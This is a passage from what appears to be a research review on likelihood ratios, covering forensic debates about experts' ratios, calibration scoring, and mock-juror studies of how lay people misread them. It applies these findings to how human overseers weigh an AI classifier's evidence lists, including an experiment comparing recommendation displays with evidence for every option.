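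The choice of model can change the likelihood ratio a lot. Lund and Iyer took a textbook example with ten glass fragments from a broken window and five from a suspect. They judged how unusual the glass was from measurements of 2,269 other glass samples. The textbook includes three curves fitted to these measurements, with different amounts of smoothing. From least to most smoothing, the curves gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72. On the European scale, the first two are "moderately strong" support and the third is "moderate", but a court would normally hear only one of them.

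Lund and Iyer think experts should do more than list their assumptions, because a list doesn't show how much the likelihood ratio would change under different ones. They want the expert to set a test for which models fit the data well enough, then report the range of ratios those models give. The expert would start with strict assumptions and relax them step by step. Lund and Iyer call the result an "uncertainty pyramid" because the range gets wider as the assumptions get weaker.

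Lund and Iyer later wrote, in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), that a juror should treat an expert's stated ratio as a new piece of evidence. A juror who hears "1,000" should ask how often this expert would say so if the glass came from the window, and how often if it didn't. Suppose that in tests the expert reported a ratio of about 1,000 for 90 of 100 pairs from the same source and 3 of 100 pairs from different sources. The juror's own ratio should then be about 30 rather than 1,000.

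The number of tests matters as well. If the expert had tried only 20 non-matching pairs and made no mistakes, the juror would still have little reason to accept a likelihood ratio of 1,000. An expert who gets 10% of non-matching pairs wrong would get through 20 without a mistake about one time in eight.

In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, Lund and Iyer (2024) call simply adopting the expert's likelihood ratio "deferential Bayes". They add that the same reasoning applies when the expert reports a computer algorithm's output. An overseer who reads "+9 decibans" next to "irregular streaks" should therefore ask how often the tool gives that score to melanomas and how often to moles.

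### The defenders' replies

In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, eleven supporters of likelihood ratios (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) called the objection a straw man. They agreed that jurors must form their own ratio and said nobody had suggested otherwise. But they argued that a juror who knows nothing about glass can't form one without help. The expert explains the ratio, lawyers question it, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it.

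They also rejected the idea that an expert's ratio falls short of some "true value". In their view, a ratio describes what a person knows, so the expert's and the juror's can differ without either being a faulty measurement. They considered it good practice to try different assumptions and said experts already did so. They added that the choice of statistical model often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation. Their biggest worry was that if courts accept ratios only when there are plenty of data, experts in fields with less data may go back to flat statements such as "this is the defendant's handwriting", which involve just as much judgement but don't show it.

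The straw man charge isn't entirely fair. Lund and Iyer pointed out in their answer that one of the eleven, Bernard Robertson, had written with G. A. Vignaux in 1992 that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". That sounds very much like an instruction to use the expert's number. More recently, Cuellar recommended that courts use the expert's ratio directly, while acknowledging the dispute.

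Despite the tone of their debate, both sides think that the court should make up its own mind and that experts should explain their assumptions. Both also value tests on cases with known answers, which Gittelson and colleagues cite as proof that experts' numbers are reasonable. They mainly disagree about whether courts already get enough of this information. For experts who rely on their own judgement, the evidence favours Lund and Iyer. Morrison and colleagues report that handwriting examiners were off by 20 percentage points on average when they estimated how common various features were.

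### Checking reported ratios against known answers

Likelihood ratios are calibrated if each reported value, such as 100, occurs about that many times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Suppose that developers test a skin tool on 10,000 confirmed melanomas and 10,000 confirmed moles, and it reports a ratio of about 100 in favour of melanoma for 500 of the melanomas. If the tool is calibrated, it should report the same ratio for about 5 of the moles. If it does so for 50, the evidence in such cases warrants a ratio of only 10, and the developers can correct the tool to report that.

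A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If it reports a ratio of 1 for every patch, it is never misleading, but it also never helps anyone tell a melanoma from a mole. Forensic scientists therefore often use a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or $C_{llr}$, which rewards both calibration and discrimination:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2} \log_2\!\left(1 + LR_j\right)\right]$$

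The first sum covers the $N_1$ test cases in which the hypothesis is true, and the second covers the $N_2$ cases in which it is false. Each case adds a penalty that is close to zero if the ratio strongly favours the truth and grows without limit as the ratio more strongly favours the wrong answer. A perfect tool scores 0, and a tool that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1.

In this invented example, two tools are tested on three melanomas and three moles, and tool B gives every case three times as many decibans as tool A.

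| True diagnosis | Tool A's ratio for melanoma | Penalty | Tool B's ratio for melanoma | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 0.05 | 27,000 | 0.00 |
| Melanoma | 8 | 0.17 | 512 | 0.00 |
| Melanoma | 1/2 | 1.58 | 1/8 | 3.17 |
| Mole | 2 | 1.58 | 8 | 3.17 |
| Mole | 1/8 | 0.17 | 1/512 | 0.00 |
| Mole | 1/30 | 0.05 | 1/27,000 | 0.00 |
| **$C_{llr}$** | | **0.60** | | **1.06** |

Both tools rank the six patches in the same order and favour the wrong diagnosis for the same two, but tool B is so overconfident that its ratios are worse than no evidence. An overseer who looked only at which diagnosis each tool favoured would miss this difference. Dividing tool B's decibans by three would give tool A's values.

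Very large ratios are hard to check in this way. If a tool reports a ratio of a million, testers would need millions of cases in which the hypothesis is false to check it. Lund and Iyer ran into this problem with computer-generated fingerprints. In 100,000 comparisons between different fingers, the matching program never gave a similarity score above 36. For a score of 37, the data could set a minimum for the likelihood ratio but no maximum, so any exact figure would have come from the choice of model.

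When an AI presents a list of evidence, developers need to test the combined likelihood ratio as well as the ratio for each item. The two detectors that responded to the same streaks would each pass a calibration test, but their combined ratio of 100 would fail.

### Reporting error rates instead

Two reports to the US government, by the National Research Council in 2009 and by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2016, focused on a simpler kind of information, how often a method gets the answer wrong. Researchers measure this by giving examiners samples whose source is known and counting the mistakes.

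Error rates seem easier to understand than likelihood ratios, but they depend on what counts as an error. Ypma reproduces the results of a large test of firearms examiners, who compared bullets with guns:

| | "Identification" | Inconclusive or other | "Elimination" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet came from the gun | 1,076 | 312 | 41 | 1,429 |
| Bullet came from another gun | 20 | 1,910 | 961 | 2,891 |

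Examiners wrongly identified the gun in 20 of the 2,891 comparisons where the bullet came from another gun, or 0.7%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the rate to 2.0%. Of all identifications, 1.8% were wrong, but this figure depends on how many of the pairs in the test matched.

Ypma turns the same results into likelihood ratios. Examiners said "identification" for 75% of the matching pairs and 0.7% of the non-matching pairs, so an "identification" has a ratio of about 109. An "elimination" has a ratio of about 1/12. Each possible answer gets its own ratio, so there is no need to decide how to treat inconclusive answers. Lund and Iyer recommend the same calculation to jurors.

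Identifications had a likelihood ratio of 17 for handwriting, 113 for shoe marks and 376 for fingerprints, although experts and the public both expect the ratio for a fingerprint identification to be more than 100,000. Ypma warns against using these figures in individual cases. Several of the studies used unusually difficult samples, and none included a second examiner, who would often check the work in a real case.

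An average also hides differences between cases. A clear fingerprint and a smudged one get the same ratio of 376 if the examiner calls both an identification. A ratio calculated for each print could distinguish them, but only if the model behind it is good. An overseer of an AI system has a similar choice between the tool's overall record and its weights for the current case. The record shows how far to trust the tool in general, but the overseer can use the weights, if they are calibrated, to identify decisions that deserve a closer look.

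### What carries over to AI explanations

Several of the forensic rules would improve AI explanations with little effort. Developers can show the prior odds separately, name the alternative hypothesis, give the number that each verbal label stands for, and publish how the tool's ratios performed on confirmed cases. They can also fix the comparisons before the classifier gives its answer. The algorithm that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use to rule out diagnoses in steps breaks this last rule, and a forensic expert who did the same would violate the European guideline. The algorithm searches for ways of dividing the diagnoses that make the classifier's choice look well supported.

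The division of labour is harder to transfer. It makes sense in court because the expert and the jury know different things. The glass expert has examined the fragments and the jury has heard the witnesses, so the jury can combine its prior odds with the expert's ratio without counting any evidence twice. A skin classifier and a clinician look at the same photograph, so the clinician may count the same feature twice. Suppose the clinician starts with odds of melanoma of 1 to 4, notices the irregular streaks and correctly raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The list then shows the streaks with a ratio of 8. If the clinician multiplies the odds by that ratio, they become 16 to 1, or 94%, even though the clinician had already taken the streaks into account.

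To use the ratios as a juror would, the clinician would have to set the prior odds before looking at the photograph, using the patient's age and history and how common melanoma is at the clinic. Few people could then ignore what they see. Treating the list as a set of claims to check against the image is probably more realistic. Jurors can rarely check glass or DNA evidence themselves, so the clinician is better off in this respect.

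In other respects the overseer is worse off. A forensic expert is supposed to have no opinion on the verdict, but a classifier's list often comes from the same calculation as its decision and will tend to support it. In court, lawyers can question the expert, ask about other hypotheses and call a second expert. Gittelson and colleagues rely on this when they say that courts don't automatically accept an expert's ratio. An overseer with a few minutes per case and nobody to question has much less protection, so the test results that Lund and Iyer demand are needed more urgently for AI than for forensic science.

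Such results should also be easier to get for a classifier. Developers can run it on thousands of confirmed cases under identical conditions, while a human examiner might manage a few dozen comparisons and would know they were a test. The results apply only to the version tested and to patients like those in the test, so a hospital would need new results after an update or a change in its patients.

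## How lay people understand likelihood ratios

The argument for reporting likelihood ratios in court assumes that judges and juries can use them. Psychologists have tested this by describing a case to mock jurors, giving them a ratio and asking how much it changed their minds. Mock jurors usually gave strong evidence far less weight than the ratio justified, and some of them treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers to find the best way of presenting a ratio, and concluded that the research doesn't yet answer the question. These experiments suggest which mistakes an overseer might make with an AI's list of evidence, although none of them involved such a list.

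### Measuring the weight a person gave the evidence

Researchers can measure the weight people give a piece of evidence by asking for their odds before and after they hear it, then dividing the second figure by the first. The result is the effective likelihood ratio. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) give the example of a juror who first thinks innocence is twice as likely as guilt, and later thinks guilt is three times as likely as innocence. The odds of guilt rise from 0.5 to 3, so the effective ratio is 6.

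Suppose the expert had told this juror that the findings were 100 times more probable if the defendant was guilty. Four jurors who all began with odds of 1 to 2 might respond like this:

| Odds of guilt afterwards | Effective likelihood ratio | What the juror did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 100 | Followed Bayes' theorem |
| 3 to 1 | 6 | Moved the right way, but too little |
| 100 to 1 | 200 | Took the ratio for the posterior odds |
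| 1 to 4 | 0.5 | Moved the wrong way |

Morrison and colleagues apply three tests to such answers. People are sensitive if they give stronger evidence more weight. They are orthodox if their effective ratio is equal or close to the ratio they heard, as Bayes' theorem requires. They are coherent if they avoid logical errors, such as those in the last two rows. Sensitivity is the easiest test to pass. For example, a juror who treats a ratio of 100 as 6 and a ratio of a million as 7 is sensitive but far from orthodox.

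### Telling strong evidence from weak

Eleven of the papers tested sensitivity, and most found it. It didn't seem to matter whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, a phrase such as "strong support", or the probability that a random person would match.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the experiments compared only two ratios that were very far apart, such as 100 and a million. In experiments with more ratios, people did not distinguish between some of them. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) used ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000. People who saw the numbers gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) used five ratios. People found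 ratios of 5 and 55 about equally convincing. They found the three ratios from 550 upwards more convincing, but about equal to one another.

Morrison and colleagues hypothesize that people may only sort ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. They recommend testing this with at least two ratios on each side of the boundary. If they are right, it would be a problem for AI displays. All three features in the worked melanoma case have ratios of 8 or less in one direction or the other, so an overseer might give the streaks, at 8, no more weight than the irregular pigmentation, at 3.

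### A million treated as less than ten

Nine papers tested orthodoxy, which is whether people change their beliefs as much as the likelihood ratio they are given warrants. In all but one, the average effective ratio, calculated from how much people's beliefs changed, was weaker than the ratio they had been given, and usually much weaker. When people were given a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often less than 10.

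People discounted smaller ratios less. In an experiment by Nance and Morris that the review covers, a ratio of 25 had a median effect of between 4.5 and 9, so people kept roughly half to two thirds of the evidence's weight, measured in decibans. For a ratio of a million (60 decibans), an effect of less than 10 means people kept less than a sixth.

No way of presenting the evidence was consistently better than the others. Bali and colleagues gave the same people a likelihood ratio of 100, a match probability of 1 in 100, and the phrase for "moderate" support, each for a different suspect. The median effect was below 10 every time. Nance and Morris also gave some people a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones, which should have spared them the arithmetic. The median effect with the chart was between 4.1 and 5.4, no better than without it.

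The one possible exception is an experiment by Bayer and colleagues, in which the typical answer was about right when people also saw a full verbal scale. But people answered on different scales before and after seeing the evidence, and Morrison and colleagues say they don't understand how the effective ratios were calculated.

### Reasons to doubt the low figures

Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers asked the question. Many experiments asked for a whole percentage. The highest effective ratio a person can show this way without claiming certainty is 9,801, by going from 1% to 99%. Someone who starts at 50% can show a ratio of at most 99. Even people who gave a ratio of a million its full weight could not have shown it in these experiments.

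Thompson and Newman tested the effect of the answer format. They asked 541 American adults to judge a sexual assault case in which an expert had linked the defendant to DNA on a bathroom tap or to a shoeprint on the floor. The evidence was either moderate, with a likelihood ratio of 100, or very strong, with a ratio of a million, though some participants heard its strength as a match probability or in words. About half the participants stated the odds of guilt in their own numbers, and their median effective ratio was 1.5. The others ticked one of 17 steps from "impossible" to "certain", and most steps were ten times apart. They moved about one step for the moderate evidence and two for the very strong evidence, which corresponds to effective ratios of about 10 and 100.

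The second group seems to have understood the evidence better, but Morrison and colleagues suspect that the scale caused part of the difference. People may have ticked a box a little higher up without paying attention to the number beside it. If so, they would have ticked the same box on a scale with different numbers, and their effective ratio would have changed although their opinion hadn't.

The averages are also crude. Effective ratios in Thompson and Newman's experiment ranged from 0.01 to 10,000, so the median describes few participants. Some other studies asked one group for their odds before the evidence and a different group for their odds after it, so they did not measure how any individual's odds changed.

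Another problem is that seven of the papers gave people a ratio about where a trace came from and then asked about guilt. A juror can be nearly certain that a defendant's shoe made a print and still think the defendant left it on an innocent visit. This juror should raise the odds of guilt by less than the ratio.

People may also have good reason not to trust the expert's number. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert admitted that it covered only coincidental matches, not laboratory errors or planted evidence. If a juror hears "one million" but thinks an innocent person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being implicated by a laboratory error and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being framed, the juror should use a likelihood ratio of only about 900.

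Thompson and Newman asked participants for their own estimates of these risks and calculated how much weight each person should have given the evidence. By this standard, people who used the 17-step scale gave DNA about the right weight but gave shoeprints too little. People who stated odds fell far short, using a median ratio of 1.5 when their own estimates justified 98. Distrust therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

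The type of evidence also affects trust. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* reports an experiment in which 897 mock jurors were less willing to convict on a voice comparison than on fingerprints. An overseer might similarly, and rightly, discount an AI's "irregular streaks" because the tool often mistakes hairs for streaks. To separate distrust from confusion, Morrison and colleagues recommend also asking people what their odds would be if they applied the ratio exactly as given.

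### Weak support read as evidence against

People sometimes treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, as if its likelihood ratio were below 1. This is called the weak-evidence effect. Martire and colleagues ran two experiments, with 494 and 411 people, in which mock jurors read about a larceny trial. When the expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution, people tended to think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. Perkins reports in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that more than half of the participants made this mistake. People who heard the same evidence as a ratio of 4.5 generally moved slightly towards guilt, as they should have.

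Martire's group compared four ways of presenting weak evidence in a 2014 experiment, which Morrison and colleagues summarise:

| How people saw the weak evidence | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| In words | 64% |
| In words, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| As a mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| As a number | 13% |

The mark on a line is the closest of these to a bar in an AI's list. The ends of the line were labelled as favouring the two rival hypotheses, and the middle as neutral. The mark was just on the prosecution's side, so people could see which way the evidence pointed, yet more than a third moved their beliefs the other way. The line had no numbers, which may have made a mark so close to the middle look like no evidence at all.

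Martire and colleagues think that expectations explain the effect. Jurors expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, so when the expert offers only weak support, they may conclude that the prosecution has a poor case. This would explain why weak evidence of innocence didn't make people think the defendant was more likely to be guilty. If the ratio is correct, jurors who discount the finding for being modest are still making a mistake. They count its weakness twice, because a ratio of 4.5 already accounts for how probable such a modest finding would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent.

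Some of these errors may be due to carelessness. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, nobody described the evidence as weak, but about 10% of people given moderate evidence and 4% of those given very strong evidence still moved towards innocence. The rates of 64% and 38% are much too high for carelessness alone to explain.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and attempts to prevent it

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. Thompson and Schumann named it in a 1987 paper. Cuellar notes that defence lawyers have used the same faulty reasoning to argue for innocence.

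Estimates of how common the fallacy is depend on how researchers test for it. Thompson and Newman showed people two statements that committed it and asked whether each correctly interpreted what the expert had said. Among people who had heard a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of the statements, compared with 78% of those who had heard a match probability and 26% of those who had heard only words. Participants across the whole experiment rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, so an overseer's assurance that a display is clear is weak evidence that they understand it.

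These rates probably exaggerate the problem. The false statements sounded much like the expert's testimony, and people may have agreed with them without noticing the difference. The fallacy was much rarer when researchers inferred it from the odds people gave. Nance and Morris found it in 2% to 9% of participants, depending on the format.

Most experiments gave people a likelihood ratio without explaining what it meant. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested whether an explanation helps. Participants watched a video in which an expert who had compared two voice recordings reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio is and how to use it.

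Many participants began with even odds, which makes their answers impossible to interpret. If the prior odds are 1 and the ratio is 30, the correct posterior odds are 30, but someone who commits the fallacy also says 30. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the correct answer would be 3, and the fallacy would still give 30. After excluding the ambiguous answers, the results were:

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
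|---|---|---|
| Updated correctly | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Only nine people in the table updated correctly, too few to show that the explanation helped. Even among those who received the explanation, more than four times as many committed the fallacy as answered correctly, and the great majority did neither.

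Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation was flawed. Its first example used even prior odds, the only case in which the fallacy gives the right answer, so it may have taught people the mistake. It also used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case. A better explanation could work better, and Morrison and colleagues still expect explanations to help. For now, designers of AI displays shouldn't assume that a short tutorial will teach overseers to use ratios correctly.

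### Telling people how often the expert is right

Ribeiro and colleagues tried giving people the expert's track record instead. In their first experiment, 738 people read about a murder case with a fingerprint as evidence. Some received a likelihood ratio, and the others learned how accurate fingerprint examiners had been on 200 test pairs, a figure that ranged from 50% to 99%. People's belief that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the size of the ratio.

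Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the accuracy levels and the likelihood ratios they tested are not equivalent, so the comparison isn't quite fair. An examiner who is right half the time provides no evidence, while even the lowest ratio in the experiment, 5, was evidence against the defendant. People therefore had more reason to change their answers across the accuracy levels than across the ratios, at least at the bottom of the range.

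They may also have just copied the percentage. In a second experiment, with 499 people, those who learned only that examiners were 63% accurate put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 63% on average. That is correct if the chance was 50% beforehand, but people who commit the prosecutor's fallacy would give the same answer.

The second experiment also combined the two kinds of information. People who heard only a ratio of 5.5 million put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 84%. The estimate was 66% when people also heard that examiners were 63% accurate, and 90% when they heard that examiners were 99% accurate, which was not significantly different from 84%. People were right to let the low accuracy override the ratio, because an examiner's mistake was far more likely than a coincidence of one in several million. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests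 that people will discount a large ratio if they can see that its source is unreliable.

### Combining several results

Almost all of this research concerns a single piece of evidence. An overseer has to combine several pieces, and likelihood ratios should have an advantage here because they only need to be multiplied. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested this on 167 medical students and 162 psychology students in Germany.

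The students imagined a virus that infects 10 people in 1,000. In one format, called natural frequencies, they learned that a test comes back positive for 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others. In the other format, they learned that the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and that a positive test multiplied them by 8. Every student tried both formats, first with one positive test and then with two.

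| | Correct answer | Natural frequencies | Odds and ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | about 8% infected | 36.2% of students correct | 21.6% correct |
| Two positive tests | about 40% infected | 4.9% correct | 10.6% correct |

With ratios, a second test means multiplying by 8 again, which raises the odds from 80:990 to 640:990. Among students who got the first answer right, 41% of those using ratios also got the second right, compared with 10% of those using natural frequencies. But of all the students using ratios, nearly nine in ten still failed the two-test problem. The most common mistake in both formats was to repeat the answer for one test, as if the second test added no information.

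Students found likelihood ratios harder to understand, yet judged the same test more accurate when they saw it described with ratios. A display that uses ratios might therefore make a tool look more accurate than it is.

Natural frequencies can work well for several findings if someone combines the findings first. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved four problems, some with two or three findings. They were right 45% of the time with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities, and a third finding made no difference. Schulz and colleagues point out that earlier studies of successive tests gave people the counts for the combined result, so they only had to pick the right ones. An AI display could also give combined counts. In the worked melanoma case, it could show that of every 100 patches with these three features,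 60 are melanomas.

### Predictions for an AI's list of evidence

If overseers behave like mock jurors, they will give strong items too little weight. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a melanoma as a mole. The prior odds of a mole are 4 to 1, and the only item listed has a likelihood ratio of 100 against the label. The probability of a mole should fall from 80% to 4%. An overseer who treats the ratio as 10 will estimate 29% and probably still reject the label. One who treats it as 1.5, the median among Thompson and Newman's participants who stated odds, will estimate 73% and may well approve the label.

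Several weak items could also wrongly outweigh a strong one if overseers shrink large ratios more than small ones, as mock jurors did. Say the prior odds are even, one item has a ratio of 100 against "mole", and three independent items each have a ratio of 4 in favour. The three multiply to 64, so the evidence is slightly against a mole, which has a probability of 39%. If an overseer treats the 100 as 10 and each 4 as 3, the probability comes out at 73%. Researchers could check for this by testing whether people count the items in each column instead of weighing them.

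Weak items may also shift people's beliefs in the wrong direction. In the larceny trial, this happened only with evidence for the side that had called the expert. A system that explains its own decision is in a similar position to that side, so weak items in the "for" column are the most likely to reduce agreement with the decision. An overseer who sees a short bar in favour of "mole" might think that the system would have found stronger evidence if the label were right. To test this, researchers could add one weak supporting item to an otherwise identical list and see whether agreement falls, and whether it falls more for wrong decisions than for correct ones.

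The seven-step verbal scale used with classifiers probably won't solve either problem. It avoids the phrase "weak support" by calling weak items "not significant", so overseers who follow the scale will ignore them. Mock jurors also weighed strong evidence no more accurately when it was presented in words than in numbers. Showing the whole scale halved the share of people whose beliefs moved the wrong way, but the effective ratios were no closer to the correct ones than with a number alone.

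The jurors judged one item of evidence, while an overseer sees many at once, each with its sign, which could help or hurt. Longer bars nearby give a short one some context, much as the full verbal scale did for the jurors, though the mark on the line suggests that showing the sign isn't enough. The overseer also has more items to combine, and most of Schulz's students couldn't combine even two. Software can do that sum and show the overseer the result.

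An experiment to test these predictions would need to ask the same overseers for their odds before and after they see the list, in cases where the prior odds are far from even. It would also need strong and weak items on both sides. All but one of the experiments in the review used only evidence that favoured the prosecution, so we know little about how people weigh evidence *against* a claim, which is the evidence overseers most need to catch mistakes.

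## Experiments that gave people evidence for and against each option

Evaluative AI shows people evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the decision to them. In the first experiment on this idea, people became better at telling a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. A second experiment, with a different task, found no benefit. The benefit in the first experiment depended on how often the model was wrong, which may partly explain why the results differed.

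### Miller's proposal

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

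Most AI decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller argues that contrastive explanations don't change this, because they give only the evidence that favours the recommendation over the alternatives.

Miller bases the proposal on research into how people make decisions. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term abductive reasoning for a process in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that makes each cause more or less plausible, and settles on one until new evidence turns up. Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in experts, who use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then examine these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against each possibility as well as for it.

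A recommendation interferes with this process because people tend to fixate on the one answer they are given. It also gives them a second problem, since a clinician trying to diagnose a patient must also work out why the system's answer was "mole". Evidence about each diagnosis directly helps the clinician diagnose the patient.

Miller also points to experiments in which explanations did little to reduce over-reliance, apparently because people hardly read them. Over-reliance fell slightly when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but participants liked those designs least. This is a reason to be cautious about the show of hands for Prudence, since people who admire that kind of help in a lecture may find it tiresome at work.

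Miller recommends the proposal for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person accountable for them has time to explore. A doctor with a difficult diagnosis fits this description, but someone who decides on hundreds of loan applications a day does not.

Evaluative AI withholds the recommendation and gives evidence about every option instead of just one, and these two changes could have separate effects.

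### The house-price trial

Le and colleagues tested both changes in *Towards the New XAI*. They recruited 302 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and asked them to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was low-, medium- or high-priced. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among the three price bands according to how likely they thought each was.

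The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses. Its confidence was high for three of those six and low for the other three, with the same split among the six it got right. Participants didn't know how often it was wrong, though the instructions warned that its evidence could be mistaken. They received a £2 bonus if they got at least nine houses right, so anyone who always followed the model would have missed the bonus.

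Participants saw weights of evidence as blue and red bars, in one of three displays:

- **Recommendation:** the model's answer, with the evidence for and against it.
- **Its evidence alone:** the same bars, but without the model's answer, so participants also didn't know which price band the bars referred to.
- **All options:** the evidence for and against each of the three bands, which participants chose from a drop-down list, without the model's answer.

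| | Recommendation | Its evidence alone | All options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Discrimination | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The discrimination figures follow from the two rows above them. People given a recommendation agreed with 82.2% of the model's correct answers and 73.9% of its wrong ones, so they barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. People given evidence for all options agreed with 75.6% of the correct answers and 53.3% of the wrong ones.

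Hiding the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance by 19.7 points, and also showing people evidence for the other options reduced it by only another 0.9 points. But hiding the recommendation alone did not make people better at spotting mistakes. They agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, and under-reliance more than doubled, to 41.2%. Showing evidence for all the options reversed most of that increase, lowering under-reliance to 24.4%, while over-reliance stayed low.

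The reason the third display worked better than the second is less clear. People who saw only the hidden answer's evidence had to guess which band the bars described. The instructions for one practice question showed them how, explaining that the bar for the house's age of 58 years was too short for the hidden answer to be "low". Many participants gave up on the bars and judged the house from its features. Some of the improvement with the third display may therefore have come from labelling the bars, not from covering every option.

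The trial also had no group that saw the recommendation together with evidence for all three bands, which would be the most relevant display for an overseer. So it doesn't show whether evidence for the alternatives would still help once people know the model's answer.

Participants who saw evidence for all options felt no more in control than those who saw a recommendation, contrary to Miller's prediction that evaluative AI would give people more control. Trust and perceived complexity were also similar for the two displays.

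### How often the model must be wrong

Evidence for all options reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, so which display is better depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and suppose that accepting a wrong answer is exactly as bad as rejecting a correct one. The two displays then lead to equally many mistakes when

$$0.739e + 0.178(1-e) = 0.533e + 0.244(1-e)$$

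The solution is $e \approx 0.24$. Evidence for all options is better if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and the recommendation is better if it is wrong less often.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Mistakes with a recommendation | Mistakes with all options | Mistakes if people accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 27 | 10 |
| 24 | 31 | 31 | 24 |
| 50 | 46 | 39 | 50 |

The trial's 50% error rate therefore favoured the new display. If the model had been wrong 10% of the time, the recommendation would have performed better than the new display.

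The last column shows that accepting all the model's answers would lead to fewer mistakes than using either display, unless the model is wrong more than about 34% of the time. The participants were lay people, many of whom had probably never seen a house in Ames, so an expert should have more to contribute. Still, good discrimination isn't enough to make an overseer useful if the model is usually right and the overseer rejects a quarter of its correct answers.

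Unequal stakes change these thresholds a lot. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, evidence for all options beats the recommendation when the model is wrong more than about 6% of the time. It beats accepting every answer when the model is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time.

All these figures assume that people would agree with the model just as often if its error rate were different. That probably isn't true, because people tend to question a tool less when they notice it is usually right. The calculation is best taken as a warning against applying the trial's result to much more accurate models.

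### What agreement means when the answer is hidden

Some of the "over-reliance" in the two groups that never saw the model's answer must have been coincidence, and the trial had no group without AI to measure how much. The fall from 73.9% to 53.3% is still meaningful, because Le and colleagues assigned people to the displays at random and everyone judged the same houses.

Because there were three price bands, people could reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Le and colleagues' formula for over-reliance includes these cases. If they used it, participants got 61% of the houses right with evidence for all options and 54% with a recommendation. If they counted only agreement with the model, those percentages are upper limits.

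The improvement in the Brier score was statistically significant but small, and all three groups scored poorly on average. Le and colleagues calculated the score from the probability that each person gave to their chosen answer, with lower scores being better. Someone who gave 50% to every chosen answer would have scored 0.25, whether the answers were right or wrong, which is better than the average in all three groups. Half of the houses were ones the model got wrong, so participants faced unusually hard cases and were too confident about them.

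### Evidence that pointed the wrong way

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to judge the same houses and explain each answer in writing. People with evidence for all options referred to the evidence most often. The other two groups relied more on the features of the house and their own knowledge.

Some of the explanations describe the kind of check that a signed list should make possible. One person who was given a recommendation overruled the model because the house was very old, which the model seemed to have overlooked. For another house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was similarly mixed, and people who could see both lists recognised that the choice was close. One of them chose "medium" because the house's age counted strongly against "low".

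For the ninth house, every bar on the list for "medium" was positive, while the list for "high" had strong evidence against that option. Everyone chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

More lists couldn't have helped, because they all came from the calculation that produced the model's wrong answer. Hiding the recommendation doesn't help either, since anyone can guess it from a list on which every bar is positive. To catch this kind of mistake, an overseer needs information from outside the model, such as a photograph of the house or knowledge of the neighbourhood.

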